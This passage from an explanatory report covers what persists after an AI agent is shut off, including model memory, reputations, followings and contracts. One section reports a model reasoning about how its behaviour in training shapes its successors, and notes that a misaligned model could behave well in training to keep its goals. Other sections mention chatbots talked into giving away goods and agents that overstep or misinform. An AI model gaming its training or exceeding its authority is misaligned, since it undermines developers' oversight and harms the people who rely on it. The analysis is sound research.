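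These audits measure chatbots' answers, which can draw on both training and live search. A chatbot that links to a page has probably just read it. The chatbots probably also relied on search rather than training for the monastery question, since it was asked within about two months of the shelling. The distinction affects the remedy because a company can block a propaganda site from its chatbot's searches in minutes, but that doesn't remove claims the model has already learned.

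### What an agent reads before an unrelated task

Reading can also influence an agent in less obvious ways than by giving it a false fact. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether an argument on one subject changes how an agent later works on another, an effect they call persuasion propagation. They first asked each agent for its opinion on a controversial topic, such as research into altering the climate. Some agents then read an argument for the opposite view and had to restate it as their own. Others had a neutral conversation of the same length, and a third group had no conversation. All the agents then wrote a program or researched an unrelated topic on the web.

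| Average per task | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, seconds | 83 | 61 | 96 |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding, seconds | 21 | 51 | 25 |

Compared with agents that had a neutral conversation, agents that read a persuasive argument spent 56% longer on web research, visited 16% more sites and spent half as much time coding. But they behaved much like agents that had read nothing, so the neutral group was the unusual one. The changes were similar whether or not an agent had adopted the new opinion, and agents that were easier to persuade did not change their behavior more. The experiment shows that earlier conversation can affect later work, but it gives little reason to think a changed belief was the cause.

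Another experiment gives somewhat better evidence that belief plays a role. Just before a task, Jeong and colleagues told agents that they believed or disbelieved a claim. Agents told they believed it made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those told they disbelieved it. A user who saw only the finished report might not realise that it rested on less research.

All the agents used small models, mainly GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers restarted them after every trial, so the results don't show whether an argument saved in an agent's memory would still affect its work weeks later. If it did, an agent's posts could keep influencing other agents after the cut-off, until someone cleared those agents' memories.

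### A model that reasons about its own training

An agent's actions can be used in training even if nobody publishes them. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model's behaviour in training therefore affects how later versions behave, and a model that understood this could try to influence the result.

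*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports reasoning of this kind in safety tests that the two reviewed for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do. It did so without being asked, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

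The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could reason in the same way, behaving well during training so that its goals survived and pursuing them afterwards. Højmark and Newman guess that the model's habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which models can learn to work out what earns a reward.

The finding shows that a current model can think about its influence on successors without prompting, but not that GLM-5.3 had any such influence. The transcripts came from tests of a finished model, so it is unknown whether the same reasoning occurred during training or, if it did, whether it changed the weights. To have such influence, a model would also have to guess correctly what its developer rewards. OpenAI notes that a model may realise it is in a safety test and still wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction.

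GLM-5.3 was also reasoning about training on its own behaviour, which is different from publishing text for other models to learn from. Developers influence successor models far more directly than either of these does. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly affect future ones, even though developers describe their current guidelines as provisional.

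### Removing the influence

Filtering means discarding documents before training. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and reduced misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. The model's average score on seven tests of general ability fell only from 49% to 48%. But such a filter also discards useful writing about AI, including examples of good behaviour. Adding good examples to unfiltered data worked better, though it lowered scores on the ability tests by two to four points.

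Filters are less likely to catch text that looks harmless. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a German-speaking version of it had written for Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained only on them never answered in German. But a model trained on those lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Neither a filter that checked each list nor a trial run on the suspicious lists alone would have found the problem. The developer would have had to train a model on the whole mixture, which is much more expensive than scanning text.

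Deduplication removes repeated copies and is fairly easy, because software can compare texts automatically. It would reduce the three copies of Holloway's guide to one, but would miss the cycling magazine's article, which gives the temperature in different words. Software that removes near-duplicates might also discard a corrected guide and keep an uncorrected copy, because the two are nearly identical.

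Provenance records show where and when a developer obtained each document. If an agent's account later turns out to be harmful, the developer can use these records to find the account's posts and leave them out of the next model's training data. The developer has to keep the records from the start, because reconstructing them for billions of pages would be very difficult. They work poorly for posts that agents publish under their operator's name and for copies on other people's sites.

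The surest way to remove the influence of unwanted documents from a model is to retrain it from scratch without them, provided the developer can find them all. Training each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, which comes to about $40,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The computing needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would cost about $4 million, and leading models can cost far more.

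Continuing to train the existing model is cheaper but less certain. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean text weakened the planted behaviour only slowly. Text that shows the opposite behaviour may act faster. When Tice and colleagues added examples of good behaviour only at the very end of pretraining, the finished model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they used about ten times as many examples throughout. Since OpenAI found no such benefit in agents, a developer would have to check that the improvement extends beyond multiple-choice questions.

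A developer won't retrain a model just to correct the washing temperature of a bicycle bag, so the mistake will probably last until the developer trains a new model on a more recent copy of the web, and perhaps longer if it reuses old data. Until then, a chatbot that looks up the answer can find the corrected page, even if its training data included the wrong one.

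## Reputations and followings without their holder

A chatbot can repeat Holloway's wrong washing temperature without mentioning where it came from. But the regulars on the cycling forum follow the advice the agent gave as Wren partly because they respect the name.

A reputation is what other people believe about whoever acts under a name, sometimes supported by a public record such as a score or a list of past answers. Revoking an agent's credentials changes neither the beliefs nor the record, but these give nobody any power until someone uses the name. For example, the regulars' trust in Wren affects what they buy only if somebody posts as Wren or reminds them of what Wren recommended. After the agent is cut off, the name may go unused, the operator or a successor may take it over, or followers may speak for it.

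### Idle names

If nobody uses the Wren account, its old answers keep their standing for a while, then lose it as regulars leave, products change, and newcomers arrive who have never heard of Wren.

Many agents' names probably fall out of use. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) covers the first two weeks of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Of 629 accounts that at first seemed to run without human prompting, 474 posted nothing in the later part of that period. Li suggests that many were abandoned experiments.

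An idle account can still be misused by anyone who gets into it. Security researchers found that Moltbook had left its database open, so a stranger could have posted as any agent on the site. An old account with a good record is more useful to a fraudster than a new one, and an owner who no longer checks it may not notice the intrusion for months.

### What a name is worth to its next holder

The value of a name is usually hard to separate from the skill of the person using it. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) separated the two by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author who sold vintage postcards, had a net score of more than 2,000 on eBay, with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no ratings and prepared matched pairs of postcard lots. A random draw decided which lot in each pair went on sale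 under the established name and which under a new one. He gave the same service under every name.

Across 198 pairs, 63% of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% under the new names. After allowing for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more under the established name, or about a dollar on a typical lot. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 19%, so the premium is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The new names also caught up a little during the experiment, as each received about ten positive ratings in twelve weeks.

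No buyer appeared to notice that the same dealer was behind all eight names. Buyers would presumably have found it just as hard to notice if Swanson had sold the established account to someone careless.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) presents a mathematical model in which a firm owns nothing but its name and customers can't see when the name changes hands. In this model, names with good records always find buyers, some of whom are bad at the job.

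Suppose customers pay £100 to a seller they believe is competent and £60 to an unknown one. If only competent sellers bought good names, customers could trust every good name, and anyone who bought one could charge £100. Any newcomer, competent or not, would then earn £40 more on the first job by buying a name, so incompetent sellers would buy names too. A competent buyer would keep the good record for longer, which makes the name worth more to them, but they also need it less because they could soon earn a good record themselves.

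Good names still carry meaning despite this. In a later version of the model, Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, found that a name's price rises after a success and falls after a failure. A bad successor therefore gradually uses up the name's value, and the successor's first customers bear most of the losses.

With an AI agent, this can happen without any sale. An operator can replace the model behind an account with a cheaper one, and customers will see the same name and record. GPT-4o's users noticed such a switch immediately, but many of them had talked to the model every day. Someone who asks Wren one question a year would have nothing recent to compare the answer with.

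It can be just as hard to tell who is behind a name. Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots to Spam*, reports that Movchan Agency pitched stories to journalists through invented publicists, some with AI-generated faces. If a journalist came to trust one of them, the firm could presumably have any employee or AI system write that publicist's next email.

### Followers who carry on

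A following can also act without anyone taking over the name, as GPT-4o's supporters did when they campaigned for it after its retirement. The largest body of evidence on followings that lose their leader comes from armed groups, because governments have killed or captured enough of these groups' leaders for researchers to compare the results.

Studies disagree about the effect of removing a group's leader. Jenna Jordan's 2009 study, as summarised in The Wilson Quarterly (2010), found that groups whose leaders were targeted collapsed less often than other groups, 70% of which collapsed. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) found that campaigns against insurgents were more likely to end quickly when governments succeeded in removing leaders. *Targeting Top Terrorists* (Price, 2012) found that removing a leader made a terrorist group more likely to end, but that the effect was weaker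 for older groups.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study compared. Governments put most effort into the groups that worry them most, and those groups may be harder to destroy whatever happens to the leader. Comparing targeted groups with untargeted ones can therefore make removing leaders look useless or harmful even if it helps. Johnston compared successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones, which is fairer because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. Insurgent attacks were more likely to decrease after successful attempts.

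The studies also measured different outcomes. A group can lose a war, or carry out fewer attacks, and still exist. Differences in the groups' ages account for some of the remaining disagreement. According to the Belfer Center's summary of Price's study, a group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as a group that kept its leader. The effect was half as large after ten years, and there may have been none after twenty, so a sample with many old groups would show little effect.

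Jordan later assembled a larger dataset of more than 1,000 removals across 180 groups. Texas National Security Review's *No Silver Bullets* describes Jordan's resulting argument that groups survive through bureaucracy, popular support and an ideology that doesn't depend on one person. This fits Price's finding, since an older group has had more time to build an organisation. Hamas has all three, and its leadership survived 81 attempts, according to a review of Jordan's book from NDU Press (2023). The researchers still disagree about backlash. Jordan found that targeted groups were more likely to increase their activity, but the Belfer Center's summary of Johnston's work reports little evidence of backlash. The way governments choose targets could also explain this difference.

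Recordings can also keep attracting followers after a leader dies. Anwar al-Awlaki, an American cleric who joined al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, recorded popular lectures in English before a US drone strike killed him in September 2011. Investigators found some of them on devices belonging to one of the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013. This doesn't show that the lectures caused the attack, because people already drawn to violence look for such material.

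Al-Awlaki's lectures stayed easy to find on YouTube for six years after his death. In November 2017, Scott Shane reported in *The New York Times* that a search for his name had returned more than 70,000 videos that autumn. After YouTube began removing al-Awlaki's own material, the same search returned 18,600, most of them news reports, debates and other videos about him. YouTube could not remove copies that people had downloaded, and the search counts don't show whether fewer people turned to violence.

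These cases are only a rough guide to AI. The risk of prison or death binds members of armed groups to each other, and an online audience has no such bond. But the factors that helped groups survive could also matter for an AI persona. A month-old following with no organisation would probably drift away, while one with a foundation, money and a cause might no longer need the persona.

Followers of a persona can also generate new statements in its voice, whereas al-Awlaki's admirers could only replay and re-edit his recordings. Some GPT-4o users made persona files that let another model produce such statements, and two groups of followers could get contradictory ones.

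### Standing earned through code

It matters whether an audience follows an AI or the people behind it, because switching off the model removes only the AI's part. One way to judge is to imagine replacing each in turn and ask whether the audience would stay.

In open-source software, contributors build a reputation when a project accepts their code, and maintainers may eventually let a trusted contributor change the software directly. Matplotlib never accepted code from MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. In February 2026, the security company Socket described a more successful contributor, Kai Gritun, a GitHub account run by an AI agent. Within about two weeks of its creation, the account had sent around a hundred contributions to almost as many projects, and several had accepted its code.

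Other developers can test code, so an AI agent's accepted contributions are fair evidence of what its model can do. But the agent's account keeps its reputation if the operator changes the model or gives someone else the password, and maintainers may check a familiar contributor's work less carefully.

The person or people behind an account called Jia Tan spent about two years earning the trust of the volunteers who ran XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and gained maintainer status. In March 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor hidden in the software through that account. Nobody has publicly established who used the account, or whether it was always the same person. An AI agent could build a similar record on many projects at once, and its operator could use the access it gained long after switching it off.

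### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is an AI persona that began posting on X in June 2024. Andy Ayrey, a researcher from New Zealand, created it by training an open model on bizarre conversations between copies of Anthropic's Claude. The account had 113,000 followers when Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* described it in autumn 2024, and about 250,000 by March 2025, according to Pirate Wires (2025).

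*Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events posted on the forum LessWrong, shows how this audience became a source of money. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to support the persona's plans. On 10 October, another X user linked a newly created cryptocurrency, GOAT, to the account. About two hours later Ayrey asked the model whether it endorsed the coin, and it said yes within twelve minutes. The coins in circulation were soon worth more than $1 billion. Later that month, a brief endorsement raised the price of a different coin by 30% within hours.

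ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* quotes Ayrey as saying that the model wrote all the posts, and Blockworks says Ayrey approved them before they appeared. These accounts can both be true. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project, Ayrey describes choosing among the model's possible continuations, and is unsure whether "the agent" is the model, its ideas or the bot as a whole. Someone who chooses between drafts has a lot of control over a public character, even without writing any of the posts.

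The audience came largely for the AI. The same jokes from an ordinary account would probably not have attracted Andreessen's grant. But people controlled nearly everything the audience gave. The grant went to Ayrey's wallet, and Ayrey managed the persona's coins. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that a foundation later became responsible for protecting the persona from outside interference. The persona's financial committee helped Ayrey decide how to handle its assets.

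If Ayrey switched the model off, the followers, the money and the foundation would remain. Another model trained on the same conversations could take over the account, perhaps without anyone noticing. The original model with a new account would start with no followers, like Swanson's new names on eBay, unless Ayrey told people where to find it. People who hold GOAT would have a financial reason to keep promoting the persona, whatever Ayrey did.

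### Moltbook

Within days of Moltbook's launch, agents on the site had apparently founded a religion, Crustafarianism, and published manifestos against humanity. The agents seemed to be gaining influence by themselves, and Li tried to find out how much of this activity came from people.

The software behind the agents wakes them on a schedule, usually every four hours or more, so regular posting suggests an agent is running by itself, and irregular posting suggests a person is prompting it. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3% of accounts) and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%).

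Moltbook went offline on 31 January after a security breach, and every account had to log in again when it returned on 3 February. Li reports that human-influenced accounts came back first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall.

This result is weaker than it looks. The 36.9% matches the first version of Li's study, which covered fewer days, while the figure in the later version is 54.8%. The outage could also have made regular agents look irregular. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, but the times given in the study are about 68 hours apart. An agent with ten gaps of four hours and one of 68 would score about 1.9, well inside the human-influenced range, even if nobody had prompted it. Elsewhere in the study, Li writes that scheduled agents resumed before their human operators did, which contradicts the main finding.

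The login requirement is more informative than the percentages. If an account could return only when a person reconnected it, then people decided which accounts came back after the shutdown, no matter how independently the agents had posted before it.

Li also traced six viral themes to their earliest posts and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. But Li could classify only four of the six originators by timing. If those four were randomly selected accounts, the chance that none would be autonomous is 0.847^4, or about 51%, so this result alone is little evidence of human authorship. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of posts before the breach to 0.06% after the restart, which is somewhat better evidence. The drop suggests that the theme depended on people who didn't return, though the joke may simply have lost its appeal.

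Few of these agents had much of a following to leave behind. Agents returned each other's comments only about 1% of the time. Roughly 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed. In the first version of the study, Li observed that agents posted "without building coherent personal brands". Most of the fame went to Moltbook itself and to the people who shared screenshots of it.

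### Ending a reputation

Public notice is the simplest remedy. In Tadelis's model, bad successors profit because customers don't know that a name has changed hands. An announcement lets customers reconsider. It should include the date the agent stopped and who, if anyone, now uses the account. Operators should also announce a change of model, since that can affect the quality of the answers as much as a new owner would. Notice won't reach everyone, and some people who see it will still trust the name, as patients often stay with a dental practice after a new dentist buys it.

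Closing the account prevents anyone from posting under it but may remove a record that people need. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep MJ Rathbun's account for that reason. On sites that release old usernames, a stranger could also register the name and pose as its former holder. Locking and labeling the account is often better, because visitors can still read the old posts and see that nobody runs the account any more. Open-source projects should also withdraw any special access the account has, since a label doesn't stop someone with the password from using it.

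A ban on transfer would stop operators from selling a trusted name. Filipovich (2000) found in several economic models that trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse, despite the usual argument that an owner who hopes to sell has a reason to behave well until the end. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, found that a ban makes people better off when starting a new business is expensive. Their model gives less support for banning the sale of online personas, which are cheap to start. A ban would also be hard to enforce because operators can hand over a password in private, and it would not cover an operator who keeps the name but replaces the AI model behind it.

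None of these measures would stop followers from speaking for a persona on their own accounts, but a clear notice makes it harder for them to pass off new statements as the original agent's.

Before locking the account, Holloway's owner could publish a last post as Wren, explaining that an AI agent wrote the answers until noon on Tuesday and that nobody will use the name again. An employee who wants to help on the forum can open a new account and mention the connection to Holloway. The company would lose some goodwill, but if forums work like eBay, a newcomer who gives good service can begin to earn it back within weeks.

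## Contracts and promises that others rely on

Locking the Wren account will not stop the mill, which accepted the agent's order twenty minutes before the cut-off and is now dyeing Holloway's cloth. The mill has a contract and can sue if Holloway refuses to pay. Unlike Wren's reputation, the mill's claim won't fade just because nobody uses the name.

Lawyers use "reliance" to mean acting on a promise or statement in a way that is hard to reverse. An operator can end most of an agent's commitments, but the loss this causes depends largely on how much the other side has already done in reliance on them.

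### An order for $40,000

Suppose an American hotel uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. On Monday morning, the agent emails a manufacturer to order 800 bathrobes at $50 each, embroidered with the hotel's name. The manufacturer accepts by email that afternoon. By the time the hotel's owner revokes the agent's credentials on Tuesday, the manufacturer has spent $15,000 on cloth and cutting.

A contract normally requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning each side gives or promises something in exchange. The order was an offer, the reply accepted it, and the parties exchanged a promise of robes for a promise of $40,000. American law also requires a signed record for most sales of goods worth $500 or more, and an email can serve as one. The only unusual feature is that nobody at the hotel saw the order.

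That doesn't prevent a contract under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, as printed in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The section also covers a program dealing with a person. The act's drafters reasoned that the intention to make a contract comes from programming and using the machine. The hotel's owner showed that intention by giving the agent a mailbox and telling it to buy supplies.

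The contract binds the hotel and the manufacturer. The act calls such software an "electronic agent", but its drafters regarded it as a tool of the person using it, so neither the agent nor the company that developed its model is a party. A federal appeals court recently took a similar approach. According to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), it held that a person who directs an agent to enter a password-protected website is responsible for the access, and the developer is not. But that ruling was about access to a website, so it doesn't settle who is bound by an agent's contracts.

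Revoking the agent's credentials on Tuesday has no effect on a contract formed on Monday, just as a purchasing manager's resignation does not cancel earlier orders. If the manufacturer writes on Wednesday to ask about the colour of the thread, the revocation may mean that nobody reads the message, and the hotel could be partly to blame for the delay.

If the manufacturer had not replied by Tuesday, the order would still be an open offer, because the manufacturer would have no way of knowing that the owner had revoked the agent's credentials. Under the act, an email counts as received once it reaches the mailbox the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody knows it is there. The manufacturer could therefore accept by email on Wednesday and bind the hotel to an order from an agent that no longer runs. To prevent this, the owner has to withdraw the order before the manufacturer accepts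 it.

### What it costs to leave

If the hotel no longer wants the robes, it can break the contract and pay damages. The usual aim of damages is to leave the manufacturer as well off as if the sale had gone ahead. For an order that the manufacturer stops partway through, this comes to roughly:

damages = expected profit + money already spent − resale value of what is left

Suppose making all 800 robes would cost the manufacturer $30,000, leaving an expected profit of $10,000, and the cut cloth could be resold for $4,000. On Tuesday the hotel would owe 10,000 + 15,000 − 4,000, or $21,000. Finished robes with another hotel's name on them are nearly worthless, so the table lists the total resale value of all 800 as only $3,000.

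| When the hotel cancels | Already spent | Resale value | Hotel owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the manufacturer accepts | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Just after it accepts | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Tuesday | $15,000 | $4,000 | $21,000 |
| When all the robes are finished | $30,000 | $3,000 | $37,000 |

The bill could be smaller if cancelling lets the manufacturer take a customer it would otherwise have turned away. Even at $21,000, cancelling on Tuesday saves the hotel $19,000 compared with paying for the robes, so the owner should keep the order if the robes are worth more than $19,000 to the hotel.

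Once the hotel tells the manufacturer to stop, the manufacturer generally can't claim for costs it could reasonably have avoided. It may finish the robes only if that seems likely to reduce the loss, for example because it can leave off the embroidery and sell them to someone else. Calling the manufacturer on Tuesday saves $16,000 compared with waiting until the robes are finished. Revoking the agent's credentials saves nothing by itself, because the manufacturer doesn't find out.

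### Orders that nobody expected

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted similar rules in 2024 in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has force only in countries that enact it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. Otherwise, the action counts as that of the person who used the system to carry it out. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists relevant facts such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the bathrobe example, all of these point to the hotel.

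Under article 7, the hotel can't escape this result merely because the order surprised its owner. The guide starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system does. But countries can also enact article 8, an exception that prevents the other party from relying on an action if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the operator did not expect it.

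Suppose the hotel has 90 rooms, buys about 200 robes a year, and wants 800 for a renovation, but its agent orders 8,000. A manufacturer that has supplied the hotel for years should suspect a mistake, so the second condition probably holds. The first condition is harder to judge, because anyone who uses a language model knows that it sometimes makes mistakes. However, the test concerns what the operator could have expected of this action, and UNCITRAL's drafters had in mind outcomes that the operator would have refused or accepted only on fundamentally different terms. A tenfold error probably qualifies, but an order for 1,000 robes instead of 800 probably doesn't.

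American courts can reach much the same result through the older law of mistake, which may release a party from a contract if the other side had reason to know of the error. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also protects individuals who make a mistake while dealing with a business's software, such as typing the wrong quantity into a form that offers no chance to correct it. That protection doesn't cover a business whose own agent makes the mistake.

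The easiest cases are those in which the customer caused the strange result. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?* (Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024) describes a car dealer's chatbot that "sold" a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 after a customer instructed it to agree to everything. The three lawyers see almost no chance that a court would enforce such a deal. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* (Hinojosa) describes a similar dispute in Britain in February 2026. A customer reportedly spent an hour talking a small company's chatbot into an 80% discount, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The details are uncertain because the story comes from a social media post. Still, a customer who needed an hour to get a discount would find it hard to argue that the owner meant to offer it.

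### Actual and apparent authority

Businesses had this problem with employees long before software. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the main American summary of the rules, and courts often follow it although it is not a statute.

In the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a legal agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the action taken. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and the belief can be traced to the principal's own words or conduct. The supposed agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to be authorised.

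Suppose the hotel's purchasing manager has bought linen from the same supplier for five years. On Tuesday the owner dismisses the manager, which ends the manager's actual authority. On Wednesday the manager orders 500 sheets from the supplier, which has not heard about the dismissal. Under section 3.11, apparent authority can outlast actual authority and continues until the supplier can no longer reasonably believe that the manager acts for the hotel. The hotel therefore probably has to pay for the sheets. Telling the supplier on Tuesday would have prevented this. The supplier might also have had reason to doubt the order if it had come from the manager's private email address.

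The rule matters less for AI agents than for human managers, because a dismissed manager can still phone in an order, but an agent without credentials or a running model can't place new ones. However, an order that the agent had already queued may still go out after the cut-off. An intruder who gets into the hotel's mailbox could also order in its name. The hotel could be liable for the intruder's order if its own carelessness led the supplier to believe that the order was genuine.

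Apparent authority is more likely to matter while the agent is still running. If the owner lowers the agent's limit from $50,000 to $5,000 without telling suppliers, a regular supplier may still reasonably accept a $40,000 order. The agent's settings also may not show what the owner authorised. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of an office worker who tells an agent to reorder "the usual printer toner". The usual brand is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. The purchase follows the spending limit and the software's rules on substitutes, but the worker may sincerely say that nobody authorised it.

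### Agent or instrument

Legal scholars disagree about whether the law of agency should apply to AI agents. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the Restatement, argues in a 2026 article that an AI agent is an instrument of the person who uses it. Her reason, as Mik explains in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), is that legal agency is a relationship between two persons. A legal agent consents to act, owes the principal loyalty and can be liable for losses, so it must be able to own something. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that an AI system can't give a user undivided loyalty, because it also follows rules set by its developer and by the company that provides it. On this view, the only plausible legal agent is the provider.

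The Restatement already classes computer programs as instruments, and an instrument can bind its owner. Helms and colleagues recount the Restatement's example of a man who trains his dog to fetch beer from a shop, where the shopkeeper bills him for it. When the dog starts making trips on its own, the owner has to pay for that beer too, because the shopkeeper had no way of knowing which trips he had ordered.

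Hinojosa would apply apparent authority directly to chatbots, because a business chooses to deploy the chatbot and customers can't see what it is allowed to promise. DeMott accepts that the doctrine could help when a business presents a tool to the public as able to act on its behalf. Mik doubts the doctrine is needed, because a business is already responsible for the tools it uses. Mik also points out that apparent authority requires the customer to perceive two parties, and a shopper who uses a bot on Amazon's website may think of the bot as Amazon itself.

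For most orders, the dispute does not affect who pays. Under either theory, the hotel owes the money for the bathrobes unless the manufacturer had good reason to suspect that something was wrong. The theories are most likely to give different results when an agent exceeds its instructions with a supplier that has never dealt with the hotel. If the agent is an instrument, the hotel is normally responsible for its malfunction. If the supplier has to prove apparent authority, it must show that the hotel did something that made the order look authorised, though giving the agent a company mailbox may be enough.

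The theories also differ on knowledge. A principal generally counts as knowing what a legal agent knows about the business at hand. If AI agents were legal agents, the hotel might count as knowing about a safety recall that its agent read but never mentioned. DeMott thinks such a rule could simplify lawsuits, but Mik is cautious because it is hard to establish what information a model has. A cut-off would make this even harder, since the owner may have deleted the only records of what the agent read.

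### Promises short of a contract

Many of an agent's promises never become contracts, often because the other side gave nothing in exchange. Under Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, such a promise can still bind its maker if the maker should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice. A court may limit the remedy to what justice requires.

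Suppose the hotel's agent had told the manufacturer, "We'll certainly be ordering 800 robes next month, so you may want to buy the cloth now," and the manufacturer had spent $15,000 but received no order. There would be no contract, but under section 90 a court might award the manufacturer the $11,000 it lost after reselling the cloth, without the $10,000 profit it had hoped for. The hotel would have a good defence if the manufacturer should have realised that plans can change.

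A current dispute in North Carolina shows how much can depend on such a promise. *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) describes the case of Laura Mack, a tenant who owed $4,000 in rent. She received emails, signed with the name of the apartment complex, agreeing that she could pay on 30 November. One included sympathy about a hole in her bathroom ceiling. Days later she received an eviction notice. The leasing office told her that an AI agent called Olivia had written the emails and granted the extension by mistake. She has lost her home and gone to court to try to reverse the eviction.

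Mack has a fairly strong case that Olivia appeared to have authority. The complex had told residents in December 2025 that Olivia could handle questions about rent, and the emails carried the complex's name. Mack may have more trouble showing that the extension was binding, since she already owed the rent and apparently promised nothing new in return. Section 90 could help if she gave up another way of paying, such as a loan from a relative, because she believed she had more time. Landymore doesn't report whether she did. A state senator has spent three years proposing a bill that would require businesses to tell people when they are communicating with an AI. That would have warned Mack, but it would not by itself decide whether the landlord had to keep the promise.

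### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A business can also be liable for false information that is not a promise. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a ticket back later, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

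Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages should apparently have been C$670.88, because the decision contains two addition errors that each reduced Moffatt's damages by C$10.

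Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving someone false information through a lack of reasonable care. Helms and colleagues instead describe the tribunal as enforcing the chatbot's promise. The distinction matters to an operator because taking care is a defence to negligence, whereas a business usually has to honour a contract however careful it was. By February 2023 Air Canada had noted the error so that it could correct the chatbot. Correcting the chatbot, or even switching it off, would have protected later customers but would not have affected Moffatt's claim.

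The ruling carries less authority than its fame suggests. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it said protected it, so a better-prepared company might have had more success.

A Chinese court reached a different result on different facts. In *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, Li (2026) reports that a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about universities, and it gave the wrong location for a campus. The chatbot insisted that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the offer did not express any legal intention and that the developer did not have to pay. The two rulings are compatible. Air Canada had provided its chatbot to answer questions about its own fares,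 so customers could reasonably rely on the answers. In the Chinese case, hardly anyone would believe that a technology company had agreed to pay 100,000 yuan if its chatbot got the location of a campus wrong.

A false statement can also cause loss even when it offers the customer nothing. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, a support bot at the software company Cursor told a developer in April 2025 about a new rule limiting each subscription to one device. The rule did not exist, but a customer who believed the bot might have cancelled a subscription or paid for a second one.

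### People hired by an agent

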